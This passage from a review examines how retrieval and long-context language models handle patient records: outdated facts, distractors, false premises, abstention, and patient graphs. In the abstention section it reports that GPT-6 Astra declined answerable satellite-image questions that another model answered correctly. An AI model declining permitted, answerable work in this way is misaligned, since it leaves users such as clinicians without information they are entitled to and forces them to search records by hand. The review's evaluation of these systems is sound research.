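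*Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) tested this on disaster reports. Each query listed several events in order, and a report counted as relevant only if it described matching events that happened in the same order. A method that aligned the two sequences did substantially better than standard searches and rerankers, so rerankers are evidently insensitive to order too, even though they compare each report with the query more closely.

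A model can also confuse the order of events in the records it is given. *TIMER* (2025), which trained a model on time-related questions about patient records, describes a baseline model that gave X-rays the wrong dates and listed unrelated past visits. On Wang and colleagues' questions about trends across two to five visits, four models got 26% to 47% right with the full history and 27% to 43% with five retrieved visits. The average was about 37% in both cases. Retrieval did little harm here because the models were bad at describing trends either way.

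### Similar but irrelevant passages

Suppose a patient takes 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day, and the record also contains an information leaflet stating that most people take 5 mg. A search for the patient's apixaban dose scores the leaflet as being as relevant as the prescription, and a model that reads both may give the wrong dose.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure how misleading such a passage is. They give a model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to reply "no response" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

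$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{no response}\mid q,p)$$

They then put the correct passage in the prompt together with a passage that scored below 0.2 (weak) or above 0.8 (hard). The table shows how many points of accuracy three of the seven models lost.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
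| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Adding one hard distractor lowered the seven models' scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, even though the right passage was also there. A weak distractor barely affected the larger models, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents helped. So distractors do harm mostly because they resemble a real answer.

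The irrelevant passages that a better search engine returns are more distracting, because a passage that a good search engine wrongly scores as relevant is likely to mislead the model too. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages were more distracting the higher they ranked, and that a reranker made those in the top five more distracting still. Reranking can still raise accuracy overall, because it also brings up the right passage more often. But if the answer is in the top-ranked chunk, a system that always returns ten chunks adds nine others chosen for their resemblance to the question.

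Training can make a model more resistant to distracting passages. After Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on hard distractors, it answered 32.0% of one set of questions correctly when no passage contained the answer, compared with 19.9% after training on ordinary reranked results. The model could get those questions right only by ignoring the passages and using what it already knew. It has no prior knowledge of a particular patient, so training for patient records would have to reward the model for declining to answer.

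### Old statements that outrank current ones

The warfarin patient's October medication list still includes warfarin, which the clinic stopped in August. The question "Is the patient still taking warfarin?" names the drug, but so do both the outdated list and the note recording that it was stopped, so similarity to the question can't show which is current. Chan and colleagues traced over half of their standard search's errors on MIMIC-IV questions to outdated evidence.

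*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) studied the problem with 892 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belongs to. It compared a store of facts that limited what it kept with a control that kept everything. Both returned the same top-ranked statement for every test question, but when the statements had no dates, accuracy differed by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 with another. The difference must have come from the lower-ranked statements. Measures of whether the current fact was in the results did not detect the difference, but a measure of contamination in the top five results ranked the two stores correctly.

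*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Keyword search placed an outdated document in the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalizing older documents reduced the outdated share to 50%, but it also reduced the current share to 70%. A similar penalty on a patient's record could hide an allergy that a doctor noted once, fifteen years ago.

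They also tested how outdated passages affect answers. Each model got seven passages with dates, only one of them current, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Six irrelevant passages | One outdated, five irrelevant | Same, newest first | Same, oldest first |
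|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 | 75.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 | −2.8 | 44.0 |

In the first two columns of scores, the passages are in order of relevance. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered the models' scores by 24 to 37 points, and the largest model's rate of wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 15.9%. Passage order also had a large effect that varied by model. Chronological order, which AlMannaa and colleagues used for retrieved chunks, was the worst here for Llama 3.1 70B and the best for Qwen2.5 7B. These are 2024 models and newer ones may handle dates better, but it would be unwise to choose an order without testing it on the model in use.

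Copied statements make patient records harder to work with than Wikipedia, because each one carries the date of the copy. The outdated warfarin list is in the newest of the four notes, so a model that follows the instruction to prefer the newest information will get the answer wrong. Copies can also displace other notes from the search results. If ten notes repeat the list and the search returns ten chunks, the August note may not be among them.

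Systems that store facts about a person have similar problems. In one case from *SAGE* (2026), a person's health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the search missed this change and returned an older one, from "Good" to "Excellent". Of 39 errors on questions about updated facts, 36 occurred because the search failed to rank stored facts in the top ten. Labelling old facts may not be enough. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly from a store that showed replaced facts as separate dated versions, and 79 of 81 when given the same history in ordinary prose. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found that contradictions between similar medical abstracts also made language models' answers less accurate and less consistent.

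### Partial evidence and sufficient context

Suppose a doctor asks what a patient's lung biopsy showed. The search returns a scan report that describes a nodule as suspicious for cancer and a note that schedules the biopsy for 4 June, but neither contains the result. The answer should state that the result is missing, but the related text may lead the model to answer "lung cancer" instead.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the context for a question as sufficient if a plausible answer follows from it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A language model can judge sufficiency without being given the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

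A sufficiency check doesn't test whether the context is true. If the search returns only the March note that starts warfarin and the October list that still includes it, the context is sufficient for the answer "yes", which is wrong. It can therefore catch the missing biopsy result but not the outdated drug list.

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is intended, since the passages often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

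The models also gave correct answers to 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these to knowledge from training, and some to lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers. A model won't have learned a patient's record in training, so it can only guess when the context is insufficient, and a benchmark with many yes/no questions will count many of those guesses as correct.

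More text can make abstention less likely even when none of it is relevant. Wang and colleagues asked 1,500 questions about laboratory results and drugs that did not appear in the patient's history. On average, the four models abstained on 92% of them when they saw only the last visit, about 80% when they saw five retrieved visits, and 76% when they saw the full history. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 93% with the last visit to 75% with the full history. A more lenient way of recognizing abstentions narrows the overall gap between those two conditions to 9 points. These rates need some caution, because a system that always abstained would score 100%.

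### What goes wrong with long context

A model that receives the whole record doesn't depend on a search, but it has to find the evidence itself. Models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Akinrele and colleagues cite the MedOdyssey benchmark, which showed the same effect with medical text. A penicillin allergy recorded in the 150th of 300 notes is therefore easier to miss than one in the last note.

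Longer inputs can make answers worse even when the evidence is well placed. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Their performance fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, although they could retrieve all the relevant information from it. Performance also fell when the evidence came directly before the question. The paper's remedy is to have the model first recite the evidence and then solve the problem from that shorter text, so that the model in effect does its own retrieval.

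In Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy was 13 to 14 points lower for the quarter of patients with the longest histories than for the quarter with the shortest. Sicker patients have longer histories, so length may not be the only cause.

Long context can also lead a model to confuse similar events. *A Living Benchmark* describes a patient with a kidney infection whose doctor needed details of the last urinary infection. Given the recent notes in bulk, Claude Opus 4.7 mixed up separate admissions and missed the culture report. With embedding search, it found the bacterium, the antibiotics that worked against it and the earlier treatment. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a patient's bouts of pancreatitis from 2020 and May 2022 but left out two later admissions when a pancreatic enzyme level was normal. The omission could make a new attack of pancreatitis look more likely than it was.

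Across the benchmark, models with a full context window recalled 76% of the facts for questions about imaging but 67% for questions about how a disease had progressed. The researchers suggest that models have trouble telling events apart when many notes summarize the same disease.

### Five ways to supply a patient's history

Akinrele and colleagues compared retrieval and long context on the same 1,000 questions from MedLoCoMo, the benchmark of invented doctor-patient conversations. Of these, 714 had answers in the patient's history and 286 rested on a false premise. Four small open-weight models answered them: Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B. Each model received the history in five ways:

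- **Full:** the whole history, or as much as fit in the model's context window.
- **Recent:** the latest admissions.
- **Episodic:** chunks of the original conversations, chosen by embedding search.
- **Semantic:** short facts that Qwen3 4B had extracted from each admission, chosen in the same way.
- **Hybrid:** chunks and facts, taken alternately from the two rankings.

All except the full history had a limit of 7,000 tokens. Gemma 4 26B judged the answers. The table gives average accuracy, with and without Mistral.

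| Strategy | Answerable, four models | Answerable, without Mistral | False premise, four models | False premise, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 44.8% | 57.4% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Recent | 44.3% | 40.2% | 30.7% | 21.2% |
| Episodic | 61.9% | 60.0% | 28.7% | 22.0% |
| Semantic | 50.2% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 23.9% |
| Hybrid | 63.1% | 61.8% | 30.9% | 25.4% |

On answerable questions, hybrid retrieval beats the full history by about four points when Mistral is excluded. Including Mistral widens the gap to 18 points, but Mistral produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it got the full history, and each failure counted as a wrong answer.

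Most of those four points come from Qwen, which scored 65.8% with hybrid retrieval and 56.9% with the full history. Qwen's window held only 32,000 tokens. Akinrele and colleagues estimate that the average history has about 35,000 tokens, while the MedLoCoMo paper reports 74,500. If the higher figure is right, less than half of a typical history fit in Qwen's window. Llama and GLM-4 had windows of 128,000 tokens, and for them hybrid retrieval led by only two points, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows that small models can do as well with 7,000 well-chosen tokens as with a whole history, but it is weak evidence that they do better.

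The best strategy also depended on the type of question. With hybrid retrieval, the models correctly answered between 71% and 91% of questions about the reasons for a treatment. On questions about how an illness had progressed, hybrid retrieval was best for Qwen and Llama, recent admissions for Mistral, and the full history for GLM-4.

The recent-admissions strategy did well only when the evidence was near the end of the history.

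| Model | Recent, evidence 0–2 admissions back | Recent, 21 or more back | Retrieval, 21 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.8% | 36.1% | 61.1% (hybrid) |
| Mistral 7B | 91.9% | 53.8% | 62.8% (episodic) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 31.7% | 50.3% (hybrid) |
| GLM-4 9B | 83.8% | 39.8% | 59.6% (hybrid) |

With episodic retrieval, accuracy fell significantly for three of the four models as the evidence became more distant. Llama was the only model whose accuracy fell significantly faster with the recent-admissions strategy than with episodic retrieval. The group of questions with the nearest evidence may be small, since all four of its percentages are consistent with a total of just 37 questions.

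Akinrele and colleagues also had the models cite their evidence, and compared the admissions cited with those that contained the answer.

| Strategy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Answers with a valid citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 46% | 49% | 50% | 88% |
| Hybrid | 40% | 41% | 48% | 88% |
| Semantic | 35% | 36% | 41% | 79% |
| Full | 21% | 22% | 28% | 45% |
| Recent | 11% | 14% | 11% | 63% |

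An answer without a citation counts as zero precision, which explains much of the low figure for the full history. Dividing precision by the share of answers with a citation gives roughly 49% for the full history and 56% for episodic retrieval. So the full history did worse mainly because the models often cited nothing, partly due to Mistral's failures. Even with the best strategy, only about half of the citations pointed to an admission that contained the evidence.

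The judge's verdicts are somewhat uncertain. A second judge, MedGemma 27B, agreed with the first on 78.7% of answers (kappa 0.575), and no clinician checked either judge's verdicts. The strategies ranked similarly under both judges. The conversations were synthetic, the models were tiny by December 2026 standards, and the embedding model was also small. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of ordinary conversations, Qwen and Llama did best with hybrid retrieval, but Mistral did best with recent history.

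### False premises

A question with a false premise asks about something that didn't happen, such as "Why did the clinic restart warfarin in September?" The safe answer is that the record shows no restart. Similarity search is poorly suited to showing that an event is missing, because it can return only text that exists. It will find the notes about starting and stopping warfarin, and a model can easily use them to produce a false reason for the restart.

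When given the full history, the models in Akinrele and colleagues' test correctly handled about one in seven of these false-premise questions, and no strategy averaged above 33.5%. This is a safety problem because clinicians misremember charts and sometimes open the wrong patient's. A system that accepts the false premise repeats the mistake with a plausible explanation and perhaps a citation to a real note. If the clinician then prescribes or documents based on that answer, the error becomes part of the patient's care.

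Accuracy on answerable questions doesn't reveal this weakness. With the full history, GLM-4 got 63.3% of the answerable questions right but only 12.2% of the false-premise questions. With extracted facts, Qwen rejected none of the 143 false premises that concerned several admissions. A model can be accurate on answerable questions and also handle false premises. With episodic retrieval, Mistral had the highest accuracy of any model on answerable questions (67.4%) and handled 48.6% of the false premises.

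*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) suggests that models accept false premises because they check whether they have enough information to answer, not whether that information is valid. Four small models solved arithmetic problems that each included an unsupported statement. The models usually pointed out that a price was missing when the statement was useless, such as where a seller was born, but they often used an invented price when the statement supplied one. They flagged problems as unanswerable 8 to 30 points less often when the invented fact was usable.

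Madiraju notes that using the price can be reasonable, since people often ask "what if" questions and nobody had told the models to reject new facts. A tool for patient records can't assume that a question is hypothetical, so its instructions need to state that facts about the patient come from the record, not the question.

### Prompts, thresholds and training for abstention

Instructions to abstain seem to help when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages that supported the answer, lacked it or contained a plausible false version of it. The prompts failed when the passages were misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar result, and says the instructions in the earlier study worked well when evidence was missing. An instruction may therefore be enough for the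 patient whose biopsy result is missing, but it is unlikely to help with the outdated warfarin list.

A badly designed prompt can make answers worse. Madiraju told one small model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. Examples in the prompt can also change how often a model abstains. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3 14B abstained on 22% of medical questions without examples and 1% with a few, while its accuracy rose from 37% to 62%.

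Giving models an explicit option to abstain does not reliably make them use it when they should. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions and let models choose "insufficient information". Even the best models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases.

Newer models abstain more in some tests, but not always when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for a model listed as ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised the rate by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

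*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images, reports more favourable results. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs with insufficient evidence, although Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. Some of the newest models were too cautious. In all three of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer 25 questions about recognizing features, 12 of which Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly every time. In a hospital, clinicians using a tool this cautious would have to search the chart by hand for facts that are recorded there.

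A threshold gives a hospital more control over this trade-off. Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence in its answer with the sufficiency check to predict whether the answer was correct. The system answers only when the combined score passes a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, it answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in one dataset, adding the sufficiency check raised accuracy on those answers by more than 5 percentage points over using confidence alone. The check gave Gemma 2 27B no benefit on a harder dataset, where the model was right only 18% of the time. To set such a threshold for patient records, a hospital would need its own questions with checked answers.

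Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. The models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a model to estimate whether its current evidence is good enough. The model chooses between answering now (A) and seeking more information (S), and its confidence comes from the scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_S$ that it gives the two options:

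$$c=\frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_S}}$$

Training pushes $c$ towards the share of attempts in which the model answered correctly from the same evidence. If it gets a question right in three of ten attempts, the target is 0.3. This suits patient records because a system with low confidence can search again before it gives up. But the target depends on reference answers. If a reference repeats the outdated warfarin list, training will teach the model to be confident when it has found only that list.

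Any test of these methods needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write "I don't know" and tests it on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench. Of these prompts, 44.7% are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would fail more than half of the test.

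## Do coded events and graph facts add anything to the notes?

A system can give the model structured facts as well as passages from notes. These facts come from three sources, which are easy to confuse because researchers may store any of them as a graph.

| Source | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's coded events | Warfarin 5 mg, dose given 4 March at 08:12 | Hospital software and billing coders |
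| A patient graph built from notes | The clinic stopped warfarin because of a bleed | A program that extracts facts from the notes |
| General medical knowledge | Fluconazole strengthens the effect of warfarin | Textbooks, papers and drug databases |

Coded events and general knowledge can contain information that the notes lack. A patient graph built from the notes holds only what a program extracted from them, so it adds no new information. It can make facts easier to find and combine, but it can also lose or distort them. A fair test of such a graph therefore compares it with a system given the same notes.

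The main experiments on coded events don't compare a model that reads only the notes with one that reads both the notes and the events, so they don't directly test whether the events add anything. In the antibiotics task of Myers and colleagues, the hospital's log of doses did worse on its own than models that had read the notes, but the log might still add information to the notes.

### How a sentence becomes a graph

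In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) turn text into a graph in three steps. The August note about the warfarin patient, for example, reads "Warfarin stopped after bleed. Apixaban started." A program first marks the mentions of warfarin, a bleed and apixaban. It then links each mention to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so that "warfarin" and "Coumadin" become the same item. Finally, it identifies how the items relate and stores each relation as an edge, a link with a subject and an object. A patient graph also needs a date on each edge.

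| Subject | Relation | Object | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | stopped because of | Bleed | 12 August |
| Warfarin | replaced by | Apixaban | 12 August |
| Apixaban | started at | Clinic visit | 12 August |
| Clinic visit | included test | Creatinine 1.3 | 12 August |

The last edge comes from the laboratory table. "Replaced by" is an interpretation, because the note only mentions the two drugs one after the other.

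A graph search starts from the items named in the question and follows edges one hop at a time. Suppose a doctor asks, "How well were the kidneys working when the patient came off warfarin?" The first hop leads from warfarin to apixaban, the second to the clinic visit and the third to the creatinine result. A passage search would probably miss that result because the laboratory report doesn't mention warfarin and reads almost the same as every other creatinine report in the record. A model that searches repeatedly could also find the result without a graph, by first finding the date of the switch and then looking for a test from that day.

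Errors build up over several hops, as they do when a search has to find several facts. If each edge is 90% accurate and errors are independent, a three-edge path is entirely correct only 73% of the time. Writing the queries is also hard. In one test in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026), a model that queried a medical graph step by step was accurate at one hop, but its balanced accuracy fell to 67% at two hops and 59% at three. Guessing between two answers would score 50%.

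Nishida and colleagues found that poor graph extraction can limit every later step. Small models trained for the task produced cleaner edges than a large model given a few examples, and those edges led to more reliable answers. The study used medical abstracts and encyclopedia articles, with questions such as which chemicals cause the diseases that clonazepam also causes. Every question could be answered from a correct graph, which may not be true of a doctor's questions.

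### Predicting outcomes from coded events

*EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) applies retrieval to coded events without clinical notes. Its data come from EHRSHOT, a benchmark whose patients have on average 2.3 times as many events as those in MIMIC-IV, often spread over decades. The model predicts what will happen to a patient, so the answer isn't in the record and the scores don't measure faithfulness.

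EHR-RAG handles numbers separately because a creatinine of 1.1 and one of 2.4 have nearly the same embedding. It groups the measurements by test and searches only the test names. A language model picks ten of the 30 best matches, and the system takes the five latest values for each test.

All other events go into chunks of 100 lines. The score of a chunk combines its similarity to the query with its position in time:

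$$s=0.75\,s_{\text{similarity}}+0.25\,s_{\text{time}},\qquad s_{\text{time}}=\max\left(e^{-a/180},\;e^{-b/3650}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of days from the chunk to the moment of prediction, and $b$ is the number of days from the start of the record to the chunk. The formula favors recent events and also early ones, which may include the onset of a disease. For a record that covers 20 years, it gives these time scores:

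| Position of the chunk | Time score |
|---|---|
| One year after the record starts | 0.90 |
| Ten years before the prediction | 0.37 |
| One year before the prediction | 0.15 |
| One month before the prediction | 0.85 |

A chunk from a year ago gets almost the lowest time score in the record, well below a chunk from ten years ago. That looks like a flaw, since a decision made a year ago, such as stopping warfarin, can matter a lot. In a record shorter than five years, the time score has little effect because every chunk gets at least 0.6. Cao and colleagues report that performance doesn't depend much on the exact settings.

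After each search, the model either replies that it has enough evidence or writes one new query of at most 15 words, for up to three rounds. It does this twice, once to find evidence that the outcome will happen and once to find evidence that it won't, then compares the two sets of evidence. For a woman who had just had surgery on a brain aneurysm, one set of queries looked for complications such as fluid on the brain, and the other looked for signs of recovery such as walking unaided. EHR-RAG correctly predicted a short stay, while two simpler methods predicted a long one.

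The table shows results with GPT-5. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

| Task | Latest 1,000 events | Standard retrieval | Random chunks | EHR-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of seven days or more | 66.5 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 44.4 | 43.4 | 49.6 | 60.9 |
| New heart attack diagnosis within a year | 58.0 | 59.8 | 47.2 | 76.3 |
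| Severity of the next anemia test | 28.4 | 20.4 | 32.4 | 44.1 |

Standard retrieval did worse than using the latest events on three tasks and worse than using random chunks on two. Similarity to a query is evidently a poor way to choose coded events for a prediction. EHR-RAG did best on every task, beating the next-best method by an average of 10.8 points.

All the methods drew on the same events, but they don't seem to have had the same instructions. EHR-RAG's final prompt includes a hint on three of the tasks, such as to answer no on readmission unless the evidence is strong, or to lean towards yes on heart attacks. The printed prompt for the rival methods has no place for such hints. Length of stay, the only task without a hint, shows the smallest gain, at 3.6 points compared with 11 to 16 on the others.

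The test sets also seem small. The published percentages for length of stay are consistent with 255 cases, of which EHR-RAG got 189 right and the latest-events baseline 177. For heart attacks, they are consistent with 241 cases, in which EHR-RAG correctly predicted 11 heart attacks and standard retrieval four, so the 16-point gain comes largely from seven patients.

When Cao and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, removing the search for evidence on both sides hurt most, lowering macro-F1 by 2.6 points on length of stay and 5.5 on anemia. The prompt for that step also contains the anemia hint, so the anemia result may mix the effects of the search and the hint. The paper also tests whether the gains carry over to other models, but the results are unusable because, almost certainly through a copying error, Claude Opus 4.5 and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B have identical scores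 with all six methods.

Cao and colleagues also compared EHR-RAG with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that can predict an outcome from a weighted count of the codes in a record. They show this comparison only as curves, not in the results tables. They report that EHR-RAG did better in most cases when the regression was trained on 1 to 16 examples of each outcome. With medium or full training data, they call EHR-RAG "comparable or superior".

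"Comparable" is a modest result for a system that calls GPT-5 several times per patient, since a regression takes almost no computing power. The hints also complicate the comparison. A regression produces a probability, and its macro-F1 depends on the cutoff above which that probability counts as a yes. Telling GPT-5 to lean towards yes has much the same effect as lowering that cutoff. EHR-RAG's main advantage is that it needs no labeled examples, which helps a hospital that wants to predict something new.

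### Patient graphs against weaker rivals

*Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (Thio, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes MediGRAF, a graph of ten MIMIC-IV patients built from the coded tables, with discharge summaries and radiology reports attached as searchable text. GPT-4o-mini translates each question into a graph query, an embedding search looks for passages, and GPT-4o writes an answer from both sets of results.

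MediGRAF's graph has 5,973 items and 5,963 edges, one for each item except the ten patients. Each edge links an admission to its patient, or a drug, diagnosis or test to its admission. MediGRAF can therefore list the drugs from an admission for pneumonia, but the edges don't show which drugs were for the pneumonia. An ordinary database query that matches admission numbers would produce the same list. Each admission has an average of 212 items one hop below it.

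On 100 simple questions, such as a date of birth or the number of admissions, the graph query alone answered 80% correctly and the full system 100%. On 31 harder questions, the figures were 52% and 100%. Thio and colleagues conclude that neither the graph nor the text search is sufficient alone, but they didn't test the text search alone. Their comparison therefore shows what passages from notes and a second language model added to coded events, but not what the graph added to the notes.

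The scoring probably widened the gap. The graph query had to return exactly the right records, while the full system seems to have earned full credit if its answer included all the relevant facts, whatever else it contained. Two physicians also rated ten answers to complex questions and flagged none as unsafe, but with so few answers, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as 26%.

*VISTA Architect* (2026) tested a patient graph for tumor boards, the meetings at which specialists plan a patient's cancer treatment. On 30 patients, the system was 96.9% accurate. A language model graded the answers out of ten, and the graph system beat keyword retrieval for every patient, by about two points on average. The keyword system used the same language models and searched entries from the same records, but it had no extracted events and no results prepared in advance. The gain could therefore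 come from processing the whole record beforehand rather than from the graph itself. Embedding search might also have scored higher than keyword retrieval. *CareGraph* (2026), which describes another patient-graph system, leaves testing it with and without the graph to a later study.

*CliCARE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines a patient graph with general knowledge. The system condenses a cancer patient's older notes, extracts dated events and arranges them in a graph. It then compares the patient's history with the treatment paths in clinical guidelines, and a language model picks the closest match. A model uses all this to write a summary and recommend treatment. Three language models graded the results from 1 to 5, and their grades correlated fairly well with those of three oncologists (about 0.7, where 1 is perfect). The table gives the grades for summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

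| Method | Chinese cancer records | MIMIC-IV cancer records |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 2.74 | 3.56 |
| BriefContext, which reads text in parts and uses no graph | 4.53 | 4.35 |
| MedRAG, which uses a graph of medical knowledge | 4.47 | 4.48 |
| CliCARE | 4.98 | 4.40 |

CliCARE scored more than two points higher than standard retrieval on the Chinese records, but BriefContext achieved 80% of that gain without a graph. MedRAG scored slightly higher than CliCARE on the MIMIC-IV records. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three judges, so it helped grade its own summaries.

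Li and colleagues don't compare their system with the obvious alternative, which is to give Gemini the whole record. Gemini could easily have read each Chinese record whole, since even the longest third averaged only 9,411 tokens. When they removed parts of the system one after another, the largest drop on the Chinese records came at the last step. That step removed both the graph and the condensing of old notes, so the graph's own contribution is unknown. For the MIMIC-IV patients, scripts had first turned coded tables into text, so the system was partly rebuilding structure that the tables already had.

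### Entities without a graph

Part of the benefit of a graph may come from recognizing medical terms, which doesn't require edges. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* (Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents CLEAR, a method that uses term recognition without graph edges. A small language model marks the medical terms in each note. For a question about alcohol dependence, for example, the system uses a medical vocabulary and synonyms from GPT-4 to select the related terms. It then retrieves about 150 words on either side of each one.

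Lopez and colleagues extracted 18 variables, such as homelessness, chronic pain or pneumonia, from 20,000 notes with six models. All three methods in the table used the same notes.

| Method | Average F1 | Input tokens per note | Seconds per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.90 | 1,100 | 5.0 |
| Embedding search | 0.86 | 3,800 | 17.4 |
| Full note | 0.79 | 6,100 | 20.1 |

The full-note average is low partly because some models had small context windows and had to read the notes in pieces. GPT-4 had a large window, and on 13 of the variables it scored 0.90 with the full note, 0.88 with embedding search and 0.97 with CLEAR. Lopez and colleagues also tested one model with settings that made CLEAR retrieve more text than embedding search. CLEAR's lead over embedding search grew, so shorter input doesn't explain it.

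GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.86 when the system relied only on the vocabulary and GPT-4's synonyms, without the terms marked in the notes. For substance use disorder, it fell by 0.40. Clinicians evidently describe some conditions in words that neither a vocabulary nor a language model would list.

These tasks suit a search by term, because a note that records chronic pain usually contains that term. The creatinine question is harder because every creatinine report contains the same term. CLEAR would find them all but couldn't identify the one that belonged to the switch from warfarin.

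### Adding a graph and nothing else

SliceBench is the fairest test of a patient graph, but also one of the smallest. Stinard asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 144 questions about six MIMIC-IV patients, first with retrieved notes alone and then with the same notes plus facts from a patient graph, including labels for how the notes asserted each fact. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers. The graph raised the score by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +5.9.

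That result is compatible with a slight loss or a useful gain, but not with a gain of 20 points on these questions. Six patients can't represent a hospital's records, and Stinard chose them to cover three levels of complexity, so each level has very few patients. The graph may help more with complex records, but the study is too small to tell. In ClinicalBench, a graph without labels or routing also scored about the same as embedding search (50.0% versus 50.8%).

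SliceBench suggests that other patient graphs showed large gains largely because they were compared with weaker systems. A hospital that already has good passage search would probably gain little, if anything, from adding a graph, unless many of its questions require several hops.

### General medical knowledge

Most studies of retrieval in medicine search textbooks, research papers or public databases, so they provide little evidence about patient records. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested this kind of retrieval with open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found inconsistent gains of only about one to two points. It compared answers with reference texts and didn't measure faithfulness. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts made 80,502 annotations of the retrieved passages, the models' use of them and the quality of the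 answers. Standard retrieval often made the answers less factual and less complete.

One explanation is that the models already know most of what the search returns. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested this with four models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. For exam questions, the models could query PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and genes. For other questions, they could query a graph of either textbook facts or facts about invented drugs and diseases. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

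| Questions | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Textbook facts | 100% | 100% |
| Invented drugs and diseases | 21.3% | 100% |

The weaker models showed the same pattern. None gained more than 1.4 points on the exam, and all reached at least 98.7% on the invented facts, where guessing among four options would score 25%.

Models can sometimes answer questions about facts newer than their training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended, and the models got about 84% right. They could often infer a drug's use from its name, because the ending indicates the drug's class. Pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer, has a name that gives no such clue, and the models got it right in only one of 12 attempts.

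*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* suggests that general knowledge can help when it matches the patient closely. A model given data on MIMIC patients ranked the correct candidate first out of five 29.3% of the time without a graph and 57.5% of the time with the relevant part of a biomedical graph. Without the one edge that held the answer, the figure fell to 29.9%. With facts about a different candidate, it was 23.7%, lower than with no graph. The gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that public knowledge is always redundant, unless the model didn't know these associations.

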